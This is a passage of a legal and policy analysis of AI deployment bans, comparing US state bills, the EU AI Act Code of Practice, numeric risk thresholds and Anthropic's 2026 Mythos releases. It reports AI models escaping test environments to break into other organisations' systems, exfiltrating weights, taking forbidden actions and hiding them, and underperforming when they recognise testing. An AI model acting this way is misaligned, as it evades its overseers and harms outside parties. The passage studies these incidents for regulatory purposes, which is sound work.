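Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, using a standard from outside the company. The Code lets the developer set its own standard but requires it to defend that standard to a regulator. This is stricter than the approach in California, New York and Illinois, where almost any justification for a looser limit is enough.

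In the American example, a developer raises its limit from 1% to 5% the day before a release because a rival has launched a similar model. A signatory that did this would have to record how and why it had changed its framework, and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days. It would also have to explain why a 5% failure rate keeps the risk acceptable, which it could not do by pointing to the rival's launch. The change might also come too late, because the Code requires a developer to have approved its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, though it does not make clear whether this deadline applies to amendments. If the developer did produce a serious argument for 5%, the Commission would have no official number to refute it with.

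The two standards also treat benefits differently. Under the Hand formula, the burden of withholding a model includes everything its users would have gained. Suppose a model carries an expected loss of 200 lives but would save 1,000 by speeding up medical research, and only withholding it would reduce the danger. A court could find the risk reasonable. The Code's acceptance test covers only the probability and severity of harm, so the 1,000 lives would not offset the risk. The Code does encourage developers to choose safeguards that preserve useful abilities, for example in biomedicine, but that concerns how to reduce a risk, not how much risk to accept. A developer could still account for benefits indirectly by setting a generous limit on acceptable risk, provided it could justify the limit in terms of risk.

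In other cases the Code may be more lenient than negligence law. If a cheap extra filter would halve a risk that is already within the developer's limit, the Hand formula requires the filter. The Code requires only the safeguards needed to make the risk acceptable, and here the risk is acceptable without the filter. The Commission could answer that the Code often calls for measures that are at least state of the art, and that the Article 55 duty to mitigate risk still applies once the risk is within a limit the developer chose.

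The Code also considers marginal risk, but it does not excuse a developer whenever dangerous help is available elsewhere. A developer may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if its model scores no higher on relevant tests and nothing suggests a material increase in risk. The developer then has lighter duties, such as fewer updates to its reports. A rival's open-weight model can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it, but not if there are reasonable grounds to think the rival's model is unacceptably risky. That exclusion limits the problem SB 1047's drafters faced, in which each dangerous release makes the next one easier to defend.

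### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office does not approve models. Under the Code, developers give it their reasoning at about the time of release, and under the Act, they notify it earlier that a model is coming.

| What the developer sends | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under the Act | Within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, even if training is unfinished | An estimate of the computing used and how the developer made it |
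| Framework | Within five business days of approving it or an update | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and the safeguards for each tier |
| Model report | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report | Why the risk is acceptable, the safety margins, test results, and any available reports from outside evaluators |
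| Updated model report | Within five business days of approval; usually at least every six months for the developer's most capable models | What has changed, and a new assessment |
| Serious incident report | Two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | What happened, who suffered harm and how the developer responded |

The model report is the most useful of these for judging a release, and its requirements go further than those in SB 1047 or SB 53. The developer must justify in detail why it accepts the risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must revisit the assessment. It must also describe how it made the decision and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It may redact the report only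 where national security law requires.

The incident rules are also broader than California's. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. This includes cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model exfiltrates them itself.

### When internal use counts

The Act's duties apply to a "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The guidelines define placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company that keeps a model to itself does not clearly meet this definition. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of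 the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models that companies have placed on the EU market.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, points towards wider coverage. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by integrating it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the exception never covers models with systemic risk. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use in the Union as putting it into service, so on a literal reading, a company that gives such a model to its engineers in Europe has placed it on the market.

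That reading is open to challenge. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The European Commission's later *General FAQ* is also narrower. It covers internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union, and leaves out the condition about systemic risk. Under that version, a developer might use a model for pure research without placing it on the market. A model used only in a company's American offices is harder still to connect to the Union market, unless the work is essential to something the company sells in Europe.

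The case for covering internal use is much stronger when the developer also sells a version of the model in Europe. The guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, as a single model. Its lifecycle begins when that run starts, and the developer must assess and mitigate risk throughout it. A more capable or less restricted version that the company keeps for its own staff therefore appears to count as part of the model it sells. Risk assessments under the Code also generally cover a developer's most advanced versions of a model, including those with few or no safeguards.

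The guidelines explain less about a model that has not yet reached the market. The law firm Orrick pointed out in *EU Commission* (2025) that the Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. It is particularly unclear what happens if a company trains a model for release, uses it internally for a year and never releases it.

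The Code's wording is wider than the Act's. It defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so a signatory has promised not to use a model internally, or even continue developing it, unless it has found the risk acceptable. SB 1047 would have let training continue. But the Code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and when certain later changes occur. Before the model goes on the market, the developer can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, so the company might use a model internally for months before completing the full assessment. The model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The AI Office can therefore learn something about AI-run research, but only afterwards. Because the Code is a means of complying with the Act, the Commission may be unable to enforce these promises for a model that the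 Act does not cover.

In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, which made it a practical question whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it does not. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

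The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because a model that breaks into a company's computers has not been supplied to anyone commercially. The Commission would have a better argument if a model involved came from the same pre-training run as a product already sold in Europe, because the duty to manage its risks would then have applied during the test. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

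### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

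The European Commission's *Article 93*, an official online copy of the provision, sets out the measures. The Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with a request. The Commission may also request safeguards if its evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, who may offer commitments.

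These powers suit a model that is already on the market. The Commission could probably restrict a model's availability before launch, but it may not receive the model report until launch day or later. It would have more trouble with a model in internal use, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market. To limit a company's internal use of a model, the Commission would probably have to present the limit as a safeguard, and it can require safeguards only after an evaluation.

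So far the Commission has used only its power to demand information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office issued its first formal requests on August 29, 2026. One set concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and an unsatisfactory answer can lead the Commission to evaluate the model. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, so that it does not have to rely on developers' reports.

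In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No public report describes the Commission restricting or recalling a model, or fining a developer over systemic risk.

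### Developers that did not sign

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. The website GPAI Safeguards lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter, the one that contains the acceptance decision.

A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. The guidelines suggest comparing its measures with the Code's and explaining any gaps. They also warn that such a developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the developer works. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce their fines in view of commitments they have carried out.

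Meta has therefore not promised to withhold a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. If it released one, the Commission would have to argue that Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risk implies a limit that the article does not state. The Code would probably be the Commission's main evidence of what adequate mitigation looks like, but Meta could reply that Parliament and the member states made the Code optional. The Commission could remove that defence by approving the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the Code general validity across the Union. The Code is in any case temporary. Once the EU has approved harmonised technical standards, a developer that meets them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Adhering to the Code does not give a developer that presumption.

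## Putting a number on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act left courts to decide which risks are unreasonable, and the EU's Code lets each developer define an acceptable risk. None of them states a probability, and company frameworks rarely do. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by late 2025, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker) identify the right danger but are too loose to enforce consistently. One company's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without defining "severe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that company at 4% for setting a risk tolerance.

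*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method for turning such phrases into numbers that outsiders can check. For misuse, the method measures expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This is the P × L side of the Hand formula, so the method shows how far anyone can currently get in calculating whether a release is unreasonable.

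### How nuclear regulators limit risk

The proposal builds on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, while a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before it needs more safeguards. Society cares about risk, but capability is much easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to choose their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Setting the limit in advance also matters, because a company that has already seen its risk estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable.

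Nuclear regulators already state tolerable risks as yearly probabilities. According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators treat a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This test is stricter than the Hand formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

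The Dutch limit for accidents that kill many people is stricter in another way. It allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold. Under a limit on expected harm, it would fall only tenfold, because one death and a 1% chance of 100 deaths would count as equally bad. A legislature that especially wants to prevent mass casualties might prefer the Dutch approach.

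### From a test score to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues apply their method most fully to cyberattacks. They first choose ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. For each one, they estimate the yearly harm without AI as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm each time, which gives $80 billion. The ten attacks add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year. The range around that estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

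Next, they estimate the harm that a model adds. They use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in 2026, as their reference. They assume that public access to a model this capable would lead to 20% more phishing attempts and that 12% of the extra ones would succeed:

16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For attacks on large companies, the success rate, P, comes from a test in which the model attacks a simulated corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, so P is set at 60%. The total is then adjusted for how the developer releases the model.

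| Form of release or use | Attackers' assumed exposure, compared with public access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.1–9%, depending on the attacker's skill | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | Close to zero | Under $0.01 billion |

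The authors compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, so thousands of small frauds would not add up to a critical harm. The figures here are yearly totals, and nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The authors acknowledge this mismatch. The table therefore does not show that releasing the model publicly would have broken a deployment ban.

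The last step is to derive a threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should add safeguards once its model, given a fixed amount of computing, completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They use a statistical lower bound on that rate so that one lucky run won't trigger the requirement, but a single success is enough to raise the bound they chose above zero.

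The threshold also does not follow from the harm estimate. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in estimated harm, about 50 times the benchmark. The paper says the threshold would hold without the dollar figures, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack and doing so marks a real change in ability. That is a sensible reason to require more safeguards, but it bases the threshold on capability rather than estimated harm. The paper also describes the threshold as a minimum for safeguards, not a rule about release.

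### Why biology and AI research need different treatment

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one, but they do not give a number. The overall chance cannot exceed the chance of getting through the hardest stage, so even excellent help with planning may add little if the laboratory work remains very difficult. No test that outsiders can repeat covers all the stages, and too few attacks have occurred to check an estimate against. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that much laboratory skill is tacit, which makes it hard to measure how much a model adds to what people could already do.

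Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk in one narrow scenario, where a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He supposes that future AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. He estimates that without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths per year from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

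AI-run research raises a different problem, because it has no particular weapon or victim. It could speed up every other danger and make loss of control more likely, but there are no attempts to count. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the pace of AI progress. Their threshold is a model that makes progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They chose it to fit the developers' own wording. Anthropic's framework refers to doubling the rate of progress, which over a year yields 12 extra months of progress. OpenAI's refers to a fivefold speed-up for "several months", and if that means three, the gain is the same:

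(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

They track progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than a model the company had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend, which did not cross the threshold.

This measure would be a weak basis for restricting internal use. It reflects progress made before the new model was available, so a developer might use the model for months before its effect on progress appeared in the index. The near-zero figure for internal use in the cyber table does not include that effect, because it covers only theft and misuse by insiders.

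### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer has a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and valuing each life at $10 million makes L $100 billion. Without the model, there is one serious attempt a year, with a 0.1% chance of success. If everyone had the model without safeguards, there would be two attempts, each with a 0.3% chance. The added probability is

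(2 × 0.3%) − (1 × 0.1%) = 0.5% a year

and the added expected harm is 0.5% × $100 billion, which is $500 million or 50 deaths a year.

The developer plans to offer the model to the public through its own servers, with a filter that removes 80% of the added risk and leaves $100 million a year in expected harm. A better filter would remove 90% and leave $50 million. It would cost $20 million a year, including the inconvenience to users whose harmless requests it refuses. That is less than the additional $50 million a year in expected harm it would prevent, so reasonable care requires the better filter.

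The developer could also delay the release for three months of extra testing. The model will be obsolete two years after the planned launch, so a delay means three months less use. That avoids a quarter of a year's remaining risk, worth $12.5 million. The testing also has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, and fixing it would cut the risk by 40% over the remaining 21 months:

50% × 40% × $50 million × 1.75 years = $17.5 million

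The delay would therefore prevent $30 million of expected harm. But users would lose three months of benefits, worth $100 million, so the Hand formula does not require the delay.

If the added probability is ten times higher, the filter prevents $500 million of harm a year and the delay prevents $300 million, so the developer must do both. If it is ten times lower, they prevent $5 million and $3 million, and the developer doesn't have to do either.

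The form of release also depends on the probability. In the next table, the better filter leaves 10% of the added risk, vetting customers leaves 1%, and limiting the model to internal use leaves 0.1%.

| Form of release or use | Yearly benefit, after safeguard costs | Added harm, low estimate | Added harm, central estimate | Added harm, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $600 million | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
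| Public access with the better filter | $400 million | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Vetted customers only | $150 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Internal use only | $100 million | $0.05 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |

Under the Hand formula, the developer must keep tightening access as long as each step prevents more harm than it gives up in benefits. On the central estimate, moving from published weights to filtered public access gives up $200 million in benefits and prevents $450 million of harm, so publishing the weights is unreasonable. Restricting the model to vetted customers would give up another $250 million in benefits and prevent only $45 million of harm, so filtered public access is reasonable. The developer may publish the weights on the low estimate, but may give only vetted customers access on the high one. A spread this wide is realistic,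 since Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help is 0.15% to 13%.

The benefits are also uncertain. They would count under both the Hand formula and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, but revenue may not reflect the value of a basic scientific discovery, for example. The figures for internal use again leave out AI-run research, which could make that row the most misleading in the table.

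On the central estimate, publishing the weights would meet the British nuclear limit but not the Dutch one. The British limit applies to the risk to each individual. Publishing adds 50 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people, or about 1 in 160 million for each person, which is far below the "broadly acceptable" level. The Dutch formula would cap the probability of an accident with 10,000 deaths at 1 in 100 billion a year. Even internal use, at 1 in 200,000, would exceed that. A law against critical harm is meant to prevent large disasters, so a limit like the Dutch one suits it better, but a legislature that copied the Dutch numbers might ban every use of the model.

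### Risk before or after safeguards

The model in the example adds $500 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and $50 million with the better filter, which is its residual risk. Under a law that set the limit at $100 million, the planned release would be legal if the limit applied to residual risk, but illegal if it applied to risk without safeguards.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that regulators need test results from both before and after safeguards are added. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be safe to offer through the developer's servers, though not as published weights. A model without dangerous abilities may be safe in either form, even if it refuses nothing. The paper found that companies rarely reported both results. Google had tested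 Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards in place, while Anthropic had mainly tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused.

A deployment ban concerns the consequences of releasing a model in a particular way, so residual risk is the natural measure. But developers will tend to underestimate it, because testers find only some of the ways around a safeguard. Small errors in estimating a safeguard's effectiveness matter most when the safeguard seems strongest. If a developer believes that vetting removes 99% of the risk but it removes only 95%, the residual risk is five times the estimate. The risk without safeguards also matters, because it is the risk if someone steals the weights.

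### Whether a rival's release lowers the risk

The example also measures marginal risk, because it subtracts the attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for dangers that exist without AI, but say the right baseline is often unclear, including whether it should count competitors' existing AI systems. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Neither baseline includes competitors' current models. A developer could instead compare its model with everything available on the day of release.

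If a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, attackers have most of the help they need. A second open release might then add only 0.05% to the yearly probability instead of 0.5%. That matches the low estimate in the table, so the developer may publish. This argument is strong because withholding the second model would deprive its users of large benefits and prevent very few attacks. Hand likewise counted only the losses that the missing precaution would have prevented. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning to recommend lighter checks for open models well below the frontier, but it warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow.

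This argument becomes a problem when every developer makes it. Koessler and colleagues worry that each might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally capable models. Each assumes the other will publish, so it puts its own marginal risk at $50 million a year. Together the releases add $550 million, but the two assessments account for only $100 million. The same thing can happen gradually. If ten developers publish one after another, each with a slightly better model that adds $45 million, the total reaches $450 million without any single release looking unreasonable.

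A law could accept part of the argument by counting the help attackers already get from rivals' published weights, since nobody can recall those. It should give a developer less credit for models that rivals run on their own servers or have only planned to release, because rivals can still fix or withdraw the former and cancel the latter. SB 1047's exclusion for public information didn't count rivals' frontier models as public sources, and the EU's Code rules out comparison with a rival's model that looks unacceptably risky. Strict rules like these prevent developers from using one another's models as an excuse, but they can also keep a model off the market when releasing it would add very little risk.

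Anterola and colleagues measure harm against a world without AI, so their method would attribute $67.9 billion in harm to each of two equally capable public models. This overstates the harm the second model adds, but it suits their purpose because they want a common minimum that no developer can lower by pointing to a careless rival.

### Objections to using numbers

Righetti's model is useful even if its estimates are very uncertain, because it separates the inputs, such as how many people could make a virus and how many of them would try. If a developer and a regulator disagree, they can see which input they disagree about and look for evidence on it, which they couldn't do with a general statement that the risk is "low". The estimates also have some outside support. Righetti asked six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records to review his work, and their median estimate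 was that AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to his own. This is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because they were reviewing his analysis.

Critics can also object that precise figures hide guesswork. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no sources for the exposure percentages and that they chose the harm from each kind of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion. Their two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies, made using different methods, were 60% and 8.4%. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If defenders could cancel 75% of the harm added by common attacks, the figure for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

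The paper stands by one conclusion, that public access adds more than $1 billion a year, because it holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime. But that check doesn't vary the assumed increases in attacks, such as 20% more phishing, which are also guesses. Those increases would have to be almost 70 times smaller to bring the total below $1 billion. That may be unlikely, but the paper has no measurements to rule it out.

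Tests can miss some of a model's abilities. On the simulated network, models completed up to 59% more of the attack when testers raised the computing budget tenfold, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails the test might pass with a larger budget. Fixing the budget makes scores comparable, but they still show only the least a model can do. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and may perform below their real ability. A safety margin helps if the developer can roughly estimate how much its tests miss, but for biology developers often can't.

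A developer has a reason to produce a low estimate if the number decides whether it can release a model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require developers to have different assessors judge each stage of an attack, which would make it harder to bias the total. They also think that, until estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. For example, crossing one could oblige the developer to notify a regulator, which might be able to veto the release. The developer would then no longer decide alone, even if it and the regulator still disagreed about the probability. With a threshold of $100 million a year, the developer in the worked example would have to notify the regulator before publishing the weights, but not before offering filtered public access. If the regulator believed the high estimate, it would want to review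 both.

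## Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026: restricted, released with safeguards, then suspended by the government

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to use or release a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It first used the model internally and offered it to selected partners. In June it released a successor to the public with safeguards, and three days later the US government forced it to withdraw that model. No deployment ban applied to these decisions, except perhaps one in New York for eight days, so any account of what a ban would have required is analysis.

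### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic published a system card, a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It was the company's first system card for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for withholding it. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help defenders fix flaws, but it can also help attackers break in.

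Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their estimates. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which supports Anthropic's view of the model's abilities but is weaker evidence about the probability of critical harm.

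SB 1047 would probably have forbidden a general release without strong safeguards, because the bill counted very damaging cyberattacks on infrastructure as critical harms. Anthropic also had a good alternative, which was to limit access to vetted partners. This kept much of the benefit to defenders and removed most of the danger, though other customers lost a better tool for programming and research. The original RAISE Act might have allowed the same general release, because its definition of critical harm probably excluded most hacking directed by people.

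### One day of review before internal use

Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of the model for six weeks when the company announced it. Anthropic made the first version widely available internally on February 24, after a 24-hour review of its alignment (whether it behaved as its developers intended). This was the first time the company had held such a review before using a model internally, and it did so because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. Anthropic described the later internal use, which included coding and generating data, as heavy.

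Anthropic later found problems that the review had not settled. In rare cases its models took actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and in even rarer cases they seemed to hide what they had done. Late in its evaluations, the company discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for previous models.

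Under SB 1047, the ban would have applied from February 24, because using the model to write the company's code is neither training nor evaluating it. Anthropic would also have had to assess beforehand whether the model could enable a critical harm, which is a different question from whether it behaves well. Under the Hand formula, Anthropic would have had to review the model for longer if the extra days would have reduced expected harm by more than the value of the lost work. The problems Anthropic found later would have helped the Attorney General argue for a longer review, but a court should judge the decision by what a careful company could have known in February.

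New York's original ban appears to have been in force from March 19 to 26, when Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally. If anyone at the company worked with the model in New York that week, the ban applied to that work, and Anthropic's low estimate of the risk would have been part of its defence.

### The policy that no longer promised a pause

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the version adopted in February 2026 dropped references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic could therefore have released Mythos Preview, its most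 capable model for hacking, to everyone without breaking the policy.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, the same day that staff began using Mythos Preview. Earlier versions set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0 removed this commitment, which was close to a self-imposed deployment ban.

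Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some safeguards that future models might need were also beyond the ability of any single company. For example, a RAND report had concluded that security against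 the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

The new RSP separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the pledge to pause with a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If that decision relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information.

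Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, most of which depend on competitors. It calls a model "highly capable" if the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
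| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one of them is careless. The policy does not require a delay in that situation, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

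The first two promises also did not apply to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company's models were improving faster than before, but it attributed the gains to causes other than AI-run research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In July it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if progress stayed steady overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research without triggering the promises.

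Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted badly to the new policy. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and would have attracted more attention than a report in which Anthropic acknowledged high risk and justified carrying on. They worried that other developers would weaken their own promises without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic would still mostly be judging itself.

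Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old pledge had been weaker than many people believed. A footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the old thresholds, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund concluded that admitting these limits was better than maintaining a pledge the company would not follow. Other critics lost trust in Anthropic because it had let people think the pledge was binding.

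The competition argument is a reasonable defence of one company's choice, but it also supports a law, because a deployment ban on every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing, at least among the companies it covered. Anthropic partly agrees, since its policy recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund replied that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been pressing harder for regulation.

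In one respect, the new RSP is closer than the old one to the legal idea of unreasonable risk, because it weighs risks against benefits. But a court applying the Hand formula would also consider whether a further precaution was worth the burden, and the policy does not make that a condition of release. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a rival's carelessness would also be a weak defense. Breaking a promise in the RSP would not automatically violate state laws such as SB 53, because Anthropic meets their requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

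### One model released in two forms

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 went at first only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic had not designed Mythos 5 to be safe for general use. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its automated tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier public model, Opus 4.8.

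Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it aimed to make such methods difficult to find and kept customer data for 30 days to detect and study attacks.

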